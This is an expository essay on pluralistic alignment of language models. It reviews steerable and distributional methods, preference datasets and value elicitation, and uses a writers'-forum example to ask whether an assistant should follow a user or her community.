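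A *steerable* model takes an attribute $a$ along with the question, such as a culture, a political school or a single value, and gives an answer consistent with it. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population $G$ would:

$$P(\text{model answers } y \text{ to } x) = \text{share of } G \text{ that answers } y \text{ to } x$$

Take the version of the writers' forum in which all 100 members would prefer a gentle forum but write bluntly only to match each other. A new member with the same preferences asks the assistant to draft a comment on a weak short story.

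An Overton-pluralistic assistant offers her a blunt comment, a gentle one and a mixed one, since each would suit plenty of readers. But on this forum a blunt comment is worth 2 to her and a gentle one 0, because of how everyone else writes. She can't learn this from the list, which would be the same if everyone else wrote gently. The assistant could attach a condition to each answer ("if most people there are blunt"), which the definition allows but doesn't require. Sorensen and colleagues worry about a different weakness, false balance, in which a poorly drawn Overton window makes a weak view look as respectable as a strong one.

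A steerable assistant given the attribute "member of this forum" drafts a blunt comment, which is correct for now. Kumar and colleagues train with subreddit names, which are attributes of this kind. But using a name as the attribute treats the group's norm as fixed. If the members changed their practice, the assistant would keep drafting blunt comments until somebody retrained it or told it about the change. The definition of steerability also leaves open whether a faithful answer reflects what members do or what they would like to do, and in this forum those are opposites. Sorensen and colleagues do warn that broad attributes can oversimplify the people they describe.

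A distributional assistant copies whatever members say when asked. If the developer asked them how they draft, it is always blunt. If he asked which practice they want, it is always gentle. The results are worse when the forum is split. Suppose 60 members write bluntly and 40 gently, and everyone then uses an assistant that matches those proportions at random. With the earlier payoffs (3 if writer and reader are both gentle, 2 if both are blunt), a comment's average value is

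$$3 \times 0.4^2 + 2 \times 0.6^2 = 1.2$$

That is less than the 2 each member gets if all are blunt. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional models mainly for simulating populations, for instance to try out a survey. They also note that randomness is unwelcome when a model's behaviour needs tight control. A developer who used a distributional model to run a shared practice would be going against that advice.

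### Models of communities as advisers

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system that can work in all three ways. The researchers fine-tuned six copies of a small language model, Mistral-7B, on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media. These "community" models then advise a larger model:

- To cover the range of views, all six comment on the question and the larger model summarises their comments.
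- To take up one perspective, the larger model picks the comment that best reflects the attribute and bases its answer on that.
- To match a population, the larger model works out its answer probabilities six times, once after reading each comment, and averages them with weights such as the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents.

The method doesn't require retraining the larger model, so it works with closed commercial models. If a community is missing, the developer can add another small model for it.

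The system did better than the alternatives, though sometimes only slightly. In one test, models had to predict a given American group's most common answers to survey questions. ChatGPT was right 53.1% of the time by itself and 56.4% with its advisers, while Llama 2 13B improved from 44.8% to 50.8%. In another test, models had to identify whether a particular value supports an action, opposes it, or could do either. ChatGPT got 73.0% right with advisers, compared with 65.9% when the researchers simply told it to reflect diverse values. That instruction also tended to produce stiff "on one hand, on the other" answers.

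The improvement on survey questions was largest when the group was a political party. This makes sense because all the advisers were trained on political media, and it suggests that the content of their training mattered. But readers of centrist news are hardly a community. On the forum, the developer could train an adviser for each section on its archive. The adviser would learn that members write bluntly, and might learn the reasons they give. It wouldn't learn that they would all prefer to stop writing bluntly unless someone had said so in a post.

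Later papers compare their own methods with this system, as *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) does with a method that relies on roles. Other findings bear on the system's design. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, inferred written "value profiles" from people's judgements, which kept over 70% of the information useful for predicting their other judgements. Groups based on these profiles predicted people's judgements far better than the same number of demographic groups did. So a developer who builds one adviser per demographic category is probably grouping people by the wrong characteristics.

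Sorensen also found that the usual training to follow instructions makes models worse at taking up perspectives and at matching populations, although models without this training are hard to use. This helps explain why the advisers are useful. *Modular Pluralism* generally got its best results with instruction-trained models that summarised or chose among other models' outputs instead of supplying the variety themselves. Sorensen's remedy, Spectrum Tuning, trains a model on more than 40 datasets to infer from examples whose judgement, or which spread of answers, to reproduce. It improved both instruction-following and several kinds of pluralism.

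### Answers too alike to choose between

All these methods need data in which people's values affect their choices. Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would find that intrusive. If every candidate answer is secular, neither group can show which kind of answer it prefers.

A small extension of the scoring formula makes the problem clear. Let $q(a)$ be the general quality of answer $a$, $g(a)$ how religious it is, and $w_u$ how much user $u$ likes that. The gap that determines her choice between $a$ and $b$ is

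$$r_u(a) - r_u(b) = q(a) - q(b) + w_u\,(g(a) - g(b))$$

If the two answers are equally religious, the last term is zero and any value of $w_u$ fits her choice equally well, so more comparisons of the same kind won't help estimate $w_u$.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026; first appeared July 2025) showed that this happens with ordinary requests. The researchers surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. For each of 20 everyday prompts, people chose among four answers. One came from a standard model, and the researchers selected the other three to express opposite poles of a value dimension and a balance between them. The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values,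 which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression.

People in every country varied widely, but their average scores clustered around the balanced position. The English answers of 21 leading language models were almost all secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of the participants' scores fell in the region the models covered.

Developers usually draw candidate answers independently from a model, with some randomness in the choice of words. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers this way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. If every answer had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, and developers would need about 23 answers for a 60% chance of getting at least one traditional answer. Adding randomness didn't reliably help, because it changes the wording more than the values.

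Their solution is *negatively correlated sampling*, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes another answer of that kind less likely. They prompted a single model for "four responses that represent diverse values". With this prompt, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

They then checked whether a model could learn from the results, using prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset with diverse raters. A GPT-4o judge labelled every comparison, always favouring one particular value. Models fine-tuned on ordinary candidates barely moved towards that value, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on candidates from the new sampling method beat the original model in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because the same judge supplied the labels and scored the results,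 the experiment shows, as intended, that models can learn a value from this data, but not that religious or traditional users would like the resulting model.

Zhang and colleagues used this sampling to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions divide on a single request. Annotators gave written reasons for 44% of the comparisons. Half the annotators completed 26 or more conversations, which is useful for personalisation.

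Despite the dataset's name, its respondents are individual annotators. Zhang and colleagues hired them through a data-labelling platform and paid them by the hour, and each chose the answer he or she preferred. Part of the sample is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but ten people who judged the same prompt may have no connection to each other. Annotators may mention a family or a religious practice in their written reasons, but the data contain no more direct record of relationships.

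The new sampling would ensure that both blunt and gentle drafts appeared, so members' choices in the divided forum could reveal its two camps. It wouldn't help in the forum where everyone conforms, because members would still pick the blunt draft even though they liked the gentle one. There, the developer would have to vary the situation in the prompt as well as the answers, for example by telling half of the members that most comments on the forum are now gentle.

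### What people value and what they think is expected

A member could also report her own view and the forum's expectations separately. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built Re³Culture, a dataset that records both. They recruited over 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with at least 150 from each. Nationality alone wasn't enough to qualify, so the screening also considered factors such as language, length of residence, family background and how people described themselves.

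In each round, a participant did the following:

1. She chose a topic, such as obligations to parents, and ranked three to five principles about how people should behave.
2. She picked a question that she considered realistic, important in her culture, and likely to get a different answer elsewhere.
3. She ranked the values that bore on the question, wrote an answer based on that ranking, and listed responses that would be inappropriate.

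Participants described both their own views and what they believed their community broadly expects, even if they disagreed with it.

On the forum, every member would give "gentle" as their personal answer and "blunt" as their account of the community. The developer would see that the members are maintaining a norm that none of them likes. None of the other datasets discussed here would show this so directly. The developer still wouldn't know what each member would do if the others changed, and members can be wrong about what others expect.

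In the data, people's personal values were similar to what they thought their community expected, but not the same. When language models simulated members of these cultures, their answers were nearly always closer to the perceived expectations than to the personal values. The answers also matched adults under 45 better than older adults, and varied less than those of real people. Telling the models which culture or demographic group to represent reduced the mismatch, but it remained substantial. This is a problem for steerable models, and probably for systems with community advisers too, because a model told to answer as a Korean may give what Koreans think their community expects instead of their own views.

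Differences between demographic groups within a culture were almost as large as differences between cultures (0.306 versus 0.354 on one measure). The between-culture figure covers four Asian countries, so a wider range of countries might show larger differences. The written answers, however, may overstate cultural differences, because participants kept only questions on which they expected their culture to stand out. The dataset therefore can't show how often culture matters in everyday requests.

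People's priorities changed considerably with the social situation. On average, conformity ranked above self-direction in questions about law and rights but below it in questions about personal life choices. A standard values questionnaire correctly predicted which of two values a participant would rank higher in a concrete situation only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The real connection may be somewhat stronger, because a language model had to translate between the questionnaire's values and those used in the situations, which adds error.

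Yao and colleagues also examined why people in PRISM preferred one answer to another. Even in conversations about values or controversial subjects, only 11.4% of the written explanations mentioned values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. They conclude that preferences are an unreliable guide to values. But Zhang and colleagues had found that PRISM's candidate answers were too alike for models to learn values from, so people may have had little reason to mention values. Yao and colleagues found no steady increase in mentions of values when two answers differed more in their values, but even the most different pairs may not have been very different.

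The researchers propose that developers ask people to rank their values explicitly. An AI judge found that 95.3% of participants' written answers fit the values they had chosen, but only about 34.9% clearly followed their ranking. When the researchers swapped the top two values, these figures fell to 84.5% and 12.5%. The order therefore carries some information, although most answers didn't reveal it. The instructions had told participants to base their answers on their rankings, so high agreement on the values themselves was likely.

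In an appendix, Yao and colleagues suggest using information about a community as a "revisable prior" when a developer knows little about a user. They don't test the idea, but the arithmetic is simple. Say that 60% of the members like bluntness, and that members pick the style they like nine times out of ten. Before a new member has picked anything, the assistant gives a probability of 0.60 that she likes bluntness. If she picks a gentle draft, this becomes

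$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} \approx 0.14$$

After a second gentle pick, it is about 0.02. The community's influence decreases as the user reveals more about herself. This is right if the community is only evidence about her taste, and Yao and colleagues say that its influence shouldn't override what she has told the system.

A community's norms matter however much an assistant knows about a user's own values. The assistant may be certain that she likes gentle comments, but the other members will still read her gentle comment as evasive, because their expectations affect what it means. A prior on her values therefore captures only part of what the community contributes, and the description of her situation should include the norms.

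### When half the answers are neutral

Sometimes people can't say which of two options is better because the comparison leaves out something they need to know. Mushkani reports a case from Montréal involving Local Intersectional Visual Spaces (LIVS), a dataset for image models that help people picture changes to streets and squares. Residents suggested 634 concepts, which the project reduced to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Eighteen people then compared pairs of generated images on three of these criteria at a time, and could answer "neutral".

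Mushkani used the results to tune the model Stable Diffusion XL with direct preference optimisation. That method needs a winner for every pair, so he left out neutral answers and combined the three judgements by majority vote. An image that looked more accessible and more comfortable but less safe than the other image in its pair counted as the winner.

Twenty-five residents then compared images from the tuned model with images from the original in a workshop.

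| Answer | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model better | 700 | 33.3% |
| Original model better | 300 | 14.3% |
| Neutral | 1,100 | 52.4% |

Residents said the tuned model's image was better in only a third of all comparisons. If neutral answers are dropped, the tuned model's preference rate is 70%. If each neutral answer counts as half a vote for each model, the rate is about 60%, and the gap between the two models' reward-model scores falls from 0.85 to 0.39.

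The neutral share is also less certain than Mushkani's 95% interval of 50.2% to 54.5% suggests, because that interval treats all the answers as independent. The 25 people gave about 84 answers each on average, and one person may press "neutral" far more readily than another. The earlier formula for people in groups also applies here. If the correlation between one person's answers were 0.1, the 2,100 comparisons would carry as much information as about 226 independent ones, and the interval would run from roughly 46% to 59%.

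Mushkani treats a neutral answer as a sign that the comparison doesn't support a ranking, and wants cities to review or limit a system's use when many answers are neutral. He found that neutral answers were more common when the images looked alike, when the prompt was vague, and when a criterion required context that the picture didn't show. These causes call for different responses. If the images look alike, tuning may have changed very little, and the neutral answers aren't evidence about residents' values. If context is missing, the developer needs to ask a better question.

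Judgments about safety can depend on context that a rating leaves out. Mushkani notes that prompts about safety can produce images with police in them. Police officers may reassure one resident and alarm another whose neighbours they often stop. Someone who knows both residents could honestly answer "neutral", and so could someone who sees no difference or is tired after 80 pictures. A single button records the same answer for all of these reasons, but a short follow-up question ("equally good, can't tell, or depends on who uses it?") would largely distinguish them.

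The forum's conformists are in the same position. A member who wants to match the others can't sensibly choose between a blunt and a gentle draft if the developer doesn't say how the others write. Her most accurate answer would be neutral, and the training method would discard it.

### Storing the reason along with the value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that such problems come from how developers write values down. They criticise rankings and utility scores for treating impulses, social pressure and addiction the same as values. They also criticise plain text, such as the principles in an AI constitution, for not specifying how one principle relates to another. For example, if a student asks a model for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean supplying them, refusing, or explaining the concepts.

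Their alternative is a *thick model of value*, which sets rules for what counts as a value or norm without deciding which ones are right. They compare it to a grammar, which constrains sentences but not what people say with them. A thick model might limit values to things people regard as part of living well, or norms to rules a community actually follows. It might also include tests of whether a value holds up from several standpoints, or whether a new value corrects a fault in an old one.

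For the forum, the three forms might look like this:

| Form | What the developer stores |
|---|---|
| Ranking | Blunt above gentle |
| Text | "Comments should be honest" |
| Thick model | Members name faults plainly because this lets writers trust their praise. A plain verdict counts as respect here, as long as most members expect it |

The last entry contains three things missing from the ranking. The first is a reason, which helps with new cases. For example, if the writer is sixteen and has never posted before, the assistant can soften its tone without damaging trust, provided that it doesn't praise what is bad. The second is what bluntness means on the forum. Edelman and colleagues distinguish rules that only regulate behaviour from *constitutive* rules, which make an act count as something, as bowing counts as a greeting. The third is the condition under which the norm holds, so the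 assistant would know to reconsider if members began to write gently.

An individualist can reply that a utility function could include the condition, as the forum's payoff table did. Edelman and colleagues accept that preference models can technically represent norm-following, but object that the models leave out its social meaning and the reasons behind it. That objection is fair, but reasons help only if they are the members' real ones and the assistant applies them well. Somebody also has to decide what qualifies as a value, and the woman in the earlier study whose religious norm was reduced to a personal "value card" had good reason to dislike a similar decision.

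Thick models have had little testing, and Edelman and colleagues themselves describe them as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Their main worked example is Moral Graph Elicitation, the procedure that produced those value cards, which three of the group had developed. Each card describes what one person pays attention to when choosing, so the cards test what thick models say about individual values much more than what they say about shared norms.

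The most developed account of social context has been tested the least, and no one has yet run a fair trial of it. Such a trial would give three assistants the same forum, each in one of the three forms, then change the forum's practice and see which assistant adjusts correctly.

| Method | What it records about the social setting | How it treats social context |
|---|---|---|
| Overton-pluralistic model | Nothing beyond the question | Ignored |
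| Steerable model | The name of a group or value | Label |
| Distributional model | How many people in a population give each answer | Label |
| *Modular Pluralism* | What each group publishes | Label |
| Community Alignment dataset | Each annotator's country and demographic group, and some written reasons | Label |
| Re³Culture | A person's own values, and what she thinks her community expects | Label, and partly a relationship |
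| LIVS | Residents' criteria, but no neutral answers in training | Ignored by the tuned model |
| Thick models of value | Reasons, social meanings and the expectations that support a norm | Relationship, mostly in theory |

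## When a user and a community disagree, whose values should the system follow?

The writers' forum now has a settled custom of gentle comments, but one member, Dora, wants blunt ones. She uses the assistant privately to criticise stories she hasn't shown to anyone, and publicly to write comments that she posts under other members' stories. The developer already knows what Dora wants and what the forum expects, so he can't work out what the assistant should do by asking more questions.

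He could follow Dora, follow the forum, follow Dora up to a limit, or apply a standard that the people affected have negotiated. If he gives the forum any say, he also needs to know who belongs to it.

### Who counts as the community?

In economics, a *principal* is someone who delegates a task to an agent, as an employer does to an employee. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats an AI system as the agent and argues that its principals depend on the setting. He divides them into *shareholders*, who build, sell, regulate or use the system, and *stakeholders*, whom it affects. One person can be both. LaCroix expects the worst failures where the two groups are separate, as in predictive policing, where software uses past arrests to decide where to send patrols. People in heavily policed areas feel the effects but have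 the least power to correct the model.

Dora's two uses of the assistant involve different people. Only she reads the criticism of her unposted story. When she posts a comment on the forum, the writer who receives it becomes a stakeholder, and so do newcomers who learn from it how people behave there. LaCroix concludes that a system can only be more or less aligned for particular principals.

This helps identify who is affected, but not who may speak for the forum. If the developer holds a vote on the custom, the result may depend on whom he allows to vote.

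| Who may vote | For gentle | For blunt |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who posts | 54 | 46 |
| Everyone who posts, except ten people whom the moderators have disciplined for bluntness | 54 | 36 |
| Everyone who posts, and 25 people who only read | 62 | 63 |

The members can't settle this with another vote, because they would first have to know who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. One common answer is to include everyone the decision affects. That favours counting the silent readers, some of whom may be silent because of the custom. But it is hard to know whom to leave out, since the custom may also affect people who will one day read the members' novels.

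Leaving out the ten disciplined members is the least defensible choice. If a real member is defined as someone who accepts gentle comments, no member can ever disagree with the custom. The developer could instead define membership by people's ties to the forum, such as how long they have taken part and whose work they read, regardless of what they think of the custom. He could also count the votes under every reasonable definition. If gentle comments won each time, he wouldn't need to settle the membership dispute. Here the result depends on the definition, so he has no clear community preference to weigh against Dora's wishes.

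Dora also edits a newspaper, where her colleagues think soft criticism wastes everyone's time. The developer can ask which community's practice a particular comment is part of, without deciding which community is really hers. A comment under a forum story is part of the forum's practice, so the newspaper has no authority over it. Her job may still help him guess what she likes, as in the revisable prior described earlier.

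Some acts fall under the practices of two communities at once. For example, a member of a forum that invites everyone to rewrite whatever they read might post a traditional story from her grandmother's village. People in the village expect nobody to alter the story. Both communities have a claim to have their practice followed, and knowing who belongs to each community doesn't settle which claim should take priority.

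### Following the user

The first argument for following Dora is that training a model on everyone's preferences at once can serve people like her badly. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooled training serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer carefully qualified ones, the model becomes direct and suits the other 40% badly.

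These mismatches add up across preferences. Suppose users split 60 to 40 on each of formality, length and tone, and the three preferences are independent. Only $0.6^3$, or about 22%, of users are in the majority on all three, so a system that follows the majority on each gives the other 78% at least one thing they didn't want.

Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. For example, Dora can get blunt criticism while everyone else still gets gentle criticism. Gârbacea also argues from autonomy that a shared default imposes somebody's norms on the user, usually those of English-speaking, Western and educated annotators, so a developer who refuses to personalise isn't neutral.

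This is convincing for private drafts, but the claim of a Pareto improvement fails for public comments, because a nervous beginner may be worse off after reading what Dora's assistant wrote about his story. Even the users who get their way can lose. Suppose each member writes one comment and receives one, and that writing bluntly saves the writer trouble worth 1 but leaves the reader worse off by 2. Unlike in the earlier forum, bluntness benefits the writer whatever the others do. If every assistant obeys its user, each member gains 1 as a writer and loses 2 as a reader, ending up 1 worse off than if all the assistants had been gentle.

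Gârbacea responds to concerns about shared standards by arguing that personalisation should have bounds. Behaviour that affects other people should be the same for all users, while behaviour that mainly affects the user can vary. The principle is sound, but she lists style and tone among the things that are clearly appropriate to personalise. That is right when the assistant is addressing Dora, but when it writes to someone else for her, the tone affects that person too. A developer applying the principle has to consider who will read the text as well as which feature he is adjusting.

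A more stubborn defender of the user could say that Dora is the author of her comments, and that dealing with rude authors is the moderators' job. Nobody expects a word processor to soften an angry letter. This comparison gets weaker as the assistant does more of the writing, because a word processor doesn't write any of the letter itself.

Letting users decide also means they have to adjust the assistant themselves. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, warn that this work may fall most heavily on minority communities, whom the defaults fit worst. A shared setting that suited such a community could save its members from each having to correct the assistant.

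### Following the community

Gabriel lists several principles that AI might follow, including an ethic of mutual recognition that centers on human relationships. He compares it to Ubuntu, a sub-Saharan African philosophical tradition based on the idea that "a person is a person through other persons". Philosophers who accept this idea disagree about what a community may ask of its members.

In "Person and Community in African Traditional Thought" (1984), the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued that people become persons in the full sense over time, by taking on obligations within a community, and that they can fail at it. He put people's duties to the community before their rights.

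Kwame Gyekye, a Ghanaian philosopher, replied in "Person and Community in African Thought" (1992) that the community only partly makes people who they are. People can also reason, make moral judgements and choose, so they can examine the community's practices and reject some of them. Gyekye called his view moderate communitarianism. It gives individual rights and the good of the community equal moral standing.

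On Menkiti's view, Dora's wish for bluntness might show that she hasn't yet learned how to comment on this forum, so the assistant should teach her. This is less insulting than it sounds, because she would be like an apprentice violinist who dislikes scales. The apprentice doesn't yet know what she would come to value in playing well, and a good teacher won't let her skip them. On Gyekye's view, the assistant could support the custom in shared spaces, but Dora would still be entitled to argue that the custom is wrong.

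The possible harm to the forum is another reason to follow its custom. Beginners post their stories because they trust that the comments will be kind. That trust takes years to build and depends on nearly everyone following the custom, and a few savage comments could destroy it. Dora benefits from it too, because without it she would have fewer stories to read.

Somebody has to speak for a community, typically the moderators or the oldest members. If duties come before rights, Dora has little to appeal to when those people are wrong. Gyekye's version gives her rights, but he accepted that they may be overridden when important communal values are at stake. The philosopher Bernard Matolino has argued that this leaves Gyekye much closer to Menkiti than Gyekye claimed. A developer would still need to know which rights can never be overridden.

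Thaddeus Metz, whose work Gabriel cites, argues that people have dignity because they are capable of communal relationships, in which they identify with others and care about their welfare. On this view, a forum that humiliates Dora for disagreeing would violate the communal ideal itself. This gives her some protection even from moderators who think rights are a foreign idea, provided they take that ideal seriously.

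These arguments are all hard to apply to a website. Menkiti distinguished a community in his sense from an association of individuals who come together for their own purposes, and the forum is closer to an association. His argument would be stronger for a village or a religious order, where people spend their whole lives together, than for a forum that Dora joined last spring.

### Following the user within limits

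A developer could have the system follow the user's values except where a rule forbids it. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposes three tiers of rules, in which a lower tier can't override a higher one.

| Tier | Who sets it | What it covers | Example on the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The company that provides the model | Content that is very likely illegal, such as threats of violence | The assistant won't write a threat for anyone |
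| Two | The model's provider, or whoever builds an application on it | Optional restrictions and requirements, such as a house style | The developer may require gentle public comments |
| Three | The user | Personal wishes | Dora asks for bluntness |

Under this scheme, a user might be free to have a rude or sarcastic assistant but not a racist or extremist one. Most differences between users never cause conflicts, because they concern choices that the upper tiers leave open. When a conflict arises, everyone knows in advance which rule takes precedence.

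The framework's weak point is that companies control both upper tiers, which set the bounds, and communities have no tier. The forum's custom counts only if the developer adopts it as a Tier Two rule, and he might decline because blunt users pay for more features. Kirk and colleagues say that clearly illegal content belongs in Tier One, but leave open which principles should fill the rest. They assume that the companies will act in good faith, or that regulators will make them. Their 2024 article again leaves open what the bounds should be and who should decide them.

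One reply is that the companies already have this power, since they can change the model whenever they like. Writing the tiers down at least shows users and communities whose decision applies to them. The forum's developer could also give up some of his power by putting the Tier Two rule for public comments to a limited vote, as suggested earlier.

It is harder for the company that provides the underlying model to do the same. Kirk and colleagues point out that its restrictions carry over to every application built on the model. If it banned harsh criticism, no forum using the model could have a custom of blunt criticism, even if all its members wanted one. This is a reason to keep the top tier short and leave matters of tone to people closer to the practice.

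### Negotiating a standard for the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, having rejected preferences as the target of alignment, propose that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They suggest some of what this involves:

- It doesn't assume that it knows what the user wants, or that a wish in one setting applies in another.
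- When a choice is hard because the options aren't really comparable, it helps her to decide without pretending that one of them is best.
- It respects her values, which may matter more than her immediate request.
- It respects other people as well, so it may try to dissuade a user who wishes someone harm out of anger, and may refuse to harm anyone directly.

This assistant also serves its user within limits, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate those limits instead of leaving them to a company. They would also allow some people more say than others. For example, a developer could give the most weight to the people a harm would hurt most, partly because they are likely to know the most about it. On the forum, these might be the beginners who receive the comments.

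Gabriel suggests ways to find principles that are fair to people who disagree. One is to look for an *overlapping consensus*, where people accept the same principle for different reasons. One forum member might support gentle comments out of kindness, and another because they attract more writers. Another way is the philosopher John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, where people choose rules without knowing what position or moral beliefs they will have. Gabriel also considers voting and public discussion, which can make a rule legitimate because people have actually endorsed it.

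Behind the veil, a forum member wouldn't know whether she was Dora, a nervous beginner or a moderator. She would probably let everyone get blunt criticism of their own unposted stories, since this would affect others so little. For public comments, she might make gentleness the default but let each writer invite blunt comments on a particular story. This would protect beginners and let Dora be blunt with writers who had invited it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving story owners a similar veto in their copyright example.

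A community's members may never actually agree on this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow norms that people *would* agree on, so they don't have to negotiate every detail. They add that if a system hardly affects outsiders, failing to agree does little harm, because each person can use their own system. They hope people will at least negotiate minimum standards for systems that do affect others badly, to avoid the worst outcomes.

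Their point about outsiders works well for Dora's private drafts. The appeal to hypothetical agreement is less convincing, because somebody has to work out what people would have agreed on. A member who believes that gentle comments ruin writers might choose bluntness as the default even behind the veil of ignorance, because she would expect it to benefit everyone.

Agreement on broad principles can also hide a dispute, as it could with the shared criteria discussed earlier. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics principles that found agreement on five ideas, including transparency and fairness, but substantial disagreement about what they meant and how to apply them.

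LaCroix argues that even a fair procedure does not remove some causes of misalignment. The members might agree on gentleness, but the software that measures it might mark every direct question as harsh, and they might have no way to inspect it. Some people will also have more influence on the procedure than others. These problems seem a better argument for audits and appeals than against negotiating. LaCroix also expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general and affect more kinds of people. That supports separate standards for separate roles, since a hundred people can negotiate how one assistant writes comments, but nobody can assemble everyone a general chatbot affects.

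### When everyone wants to change a private choice

All of these answers leave room for some private sphere, but no system can guarantee people one and also always follow their unanimous preferences. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in "The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal" (1970) for any rule that has to work whatever people's preferences are. Following unanimous preferences means never choosing an option if everyone prefers another available one. Guaranteeing a private sphere means, at a minimum, letting at least two people each decide between one pair of options.

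Suppose the developer is testing a single blunt setting for private drafts. He can give it to Dora, to a member called Paul, or to nobody. Paul hates bluntness and would rather nobody had the setting. If someone must have it, he would rather take it himself and ignore it, because he thinks it would make Dora even harsher. Dora would like to have it, but she thinks Paul's vague stories need it more.

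| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | Nobody has it | Paul has it | Dora has it |
| Dora | Paul has it | Dora has it | Nobody has it |

The choice between "Paul has it" and "nobody has it" concerns only Paul's drafts, so he decides, and he prefers nobody. The choice between "Dora has it" and "nobody has it" concerns only Dora's drafts, so she decides, and she prefers to have it. But both of them would rather Paul had it than Dora. Writing $\succ$ for "should come before", we get

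$$\text{Paul} \succ \text{Dora} \succ \text{nobody} \succ \text{Paul}$$

Whichever option the developer picks, he either overrides one person's decision about their own drafts or chooses something that both people think is worse than another available option.

Paul and Dora could agree that he will take the setting so that she won't. But Paul would then want to switch it off, so somebody would have to check how he used it in private. Sen raised this kind of objection to solving the problem by contract, because enforcing the contract would invade the private life that the right was meant to protect.

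The simplest solution is to ignore what Dora and Paul think about each other's drafts, even where they agree. Dora then gets the setting. This gives up the rule that a unanimous preference always wins, which earlier looked like the least controversial of Arrow's conditions. The earlier advice to ask members what the whole forum should do also needs an exception for private drafts, because there the developer would be collecting opinions on choices that aren't the respondents' to make.

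### A forum that silences its critics

A private sphere lets Dora write as she likes, but it doesn't give her a chance to change the custom. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguished two kinds of claims a group may make. *External protections* shield the group from the decisions of outsiders, such as a larger society that could outvote or outbid it. *Internal restrictions* limit what the group's own members may do, to protect the group from dissent. Kymlicka argued that liberals should accept some external protections where they make groups more equal, but should reject internal restrictions on members' basic freedom to question and revise the group's practices.

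Suppose the moderators ask the developer to stop a publisher's marketing bots from posting on the forum. That is an external protection, and he can agree without limiting any member. Then they ask him to make the assistant refuse to help members write posts against the gentleness rule. That is an especially serious internal restriction, because it uses the members' own tool to make it harder for them to change a rule that governs them.

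Some requests do both. A ban on quoting forum threads elsewhere protects beginners from mockery by strangers, but it also stops Dora from asking outsiders whether the moderators have treated her fairly. The developer could support a narrower rule that bans quoting other people's stories but lets members quote the moderators' decisions.

The gentleness rule restricts Dora, but not every restriction on members is objectionable. Kymlicka recognised that every society demands something of its members, such as paying taxes. The rule becomes objectionable if Dora can no longer argue against it. The developer can test this by having the assistant write her objection as gently as possible and seeing whether the moderators let it stand. If they remove every version, they are suppressing dissent as well as enforcing a tone.

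Majority support is also not enough to decide whose values the system should follow. Gabriel argues that technology may need built-in constraints against oppressive practices even when those practices have widespread support within a society. Apparent support is also poor evidence once the critics have left, as with the forum's vote totals.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas is more permissive, holding that a group may largely run itself as it likes if its members are free to leave. This view suits the forum better than most communities, because Dora can close her account at any time. Leaving would be harder if her closest friends and ten years of her work were there, and much harder if the community were her family or her church. Freedom to leave also doesn't help someone who wants to stay and change things.

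Kymlicka was cautious about outsiders forcing liberal rules on a group, but a developer can share that caution and still refuse to build a tool for silencing members. Refusing would not mean taking over the forum, since the moderators could still delete Dora's posts themselves, in full view of everyone.

### Dora's drafts and Dora's posts

The four answers can now be applied to Dora's two requests.

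| Whose values the assistant follows | Private drafts | Public posts |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | Blunt | Blunt, and the moderators deal with the result |
| The community's | Blunt on Gyekye's view; on Menkiti's, perhaps gentle while she learns the practice | Gentle |
| The user's, within limits | Blunt, unless a company has forbidden it | Blunt, unless the developer has made gentleness a rule |
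| A negotiated standard | Blunt | Whatever the people affected agreed on, for instance gentle unless the writer has invited bluntness |

In private, almost every answer gives Dora what she asked for. Menkiti's argument is the exception, but it is weak here. It might justify encouraging her to try the forum's way, but hardly insisting on it when nobody else will see the result. Other members may worry that blunt criticism at home will make her harsher in public, but they can wait and see how she behaves there.

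In public, the system shouldn't follow Dora's wishes alone, because much of any harm falls on the reader. The developer shouldn't simply obey the moderators either, since they may not speak for the members. A negotiated standard has the best claim to be followed, but only if Dora had a real chance to argue for something else and can still try to change it. Until the forum has such a standard, a developer who makes gentleness the default should acknowledge that he is using his own power.

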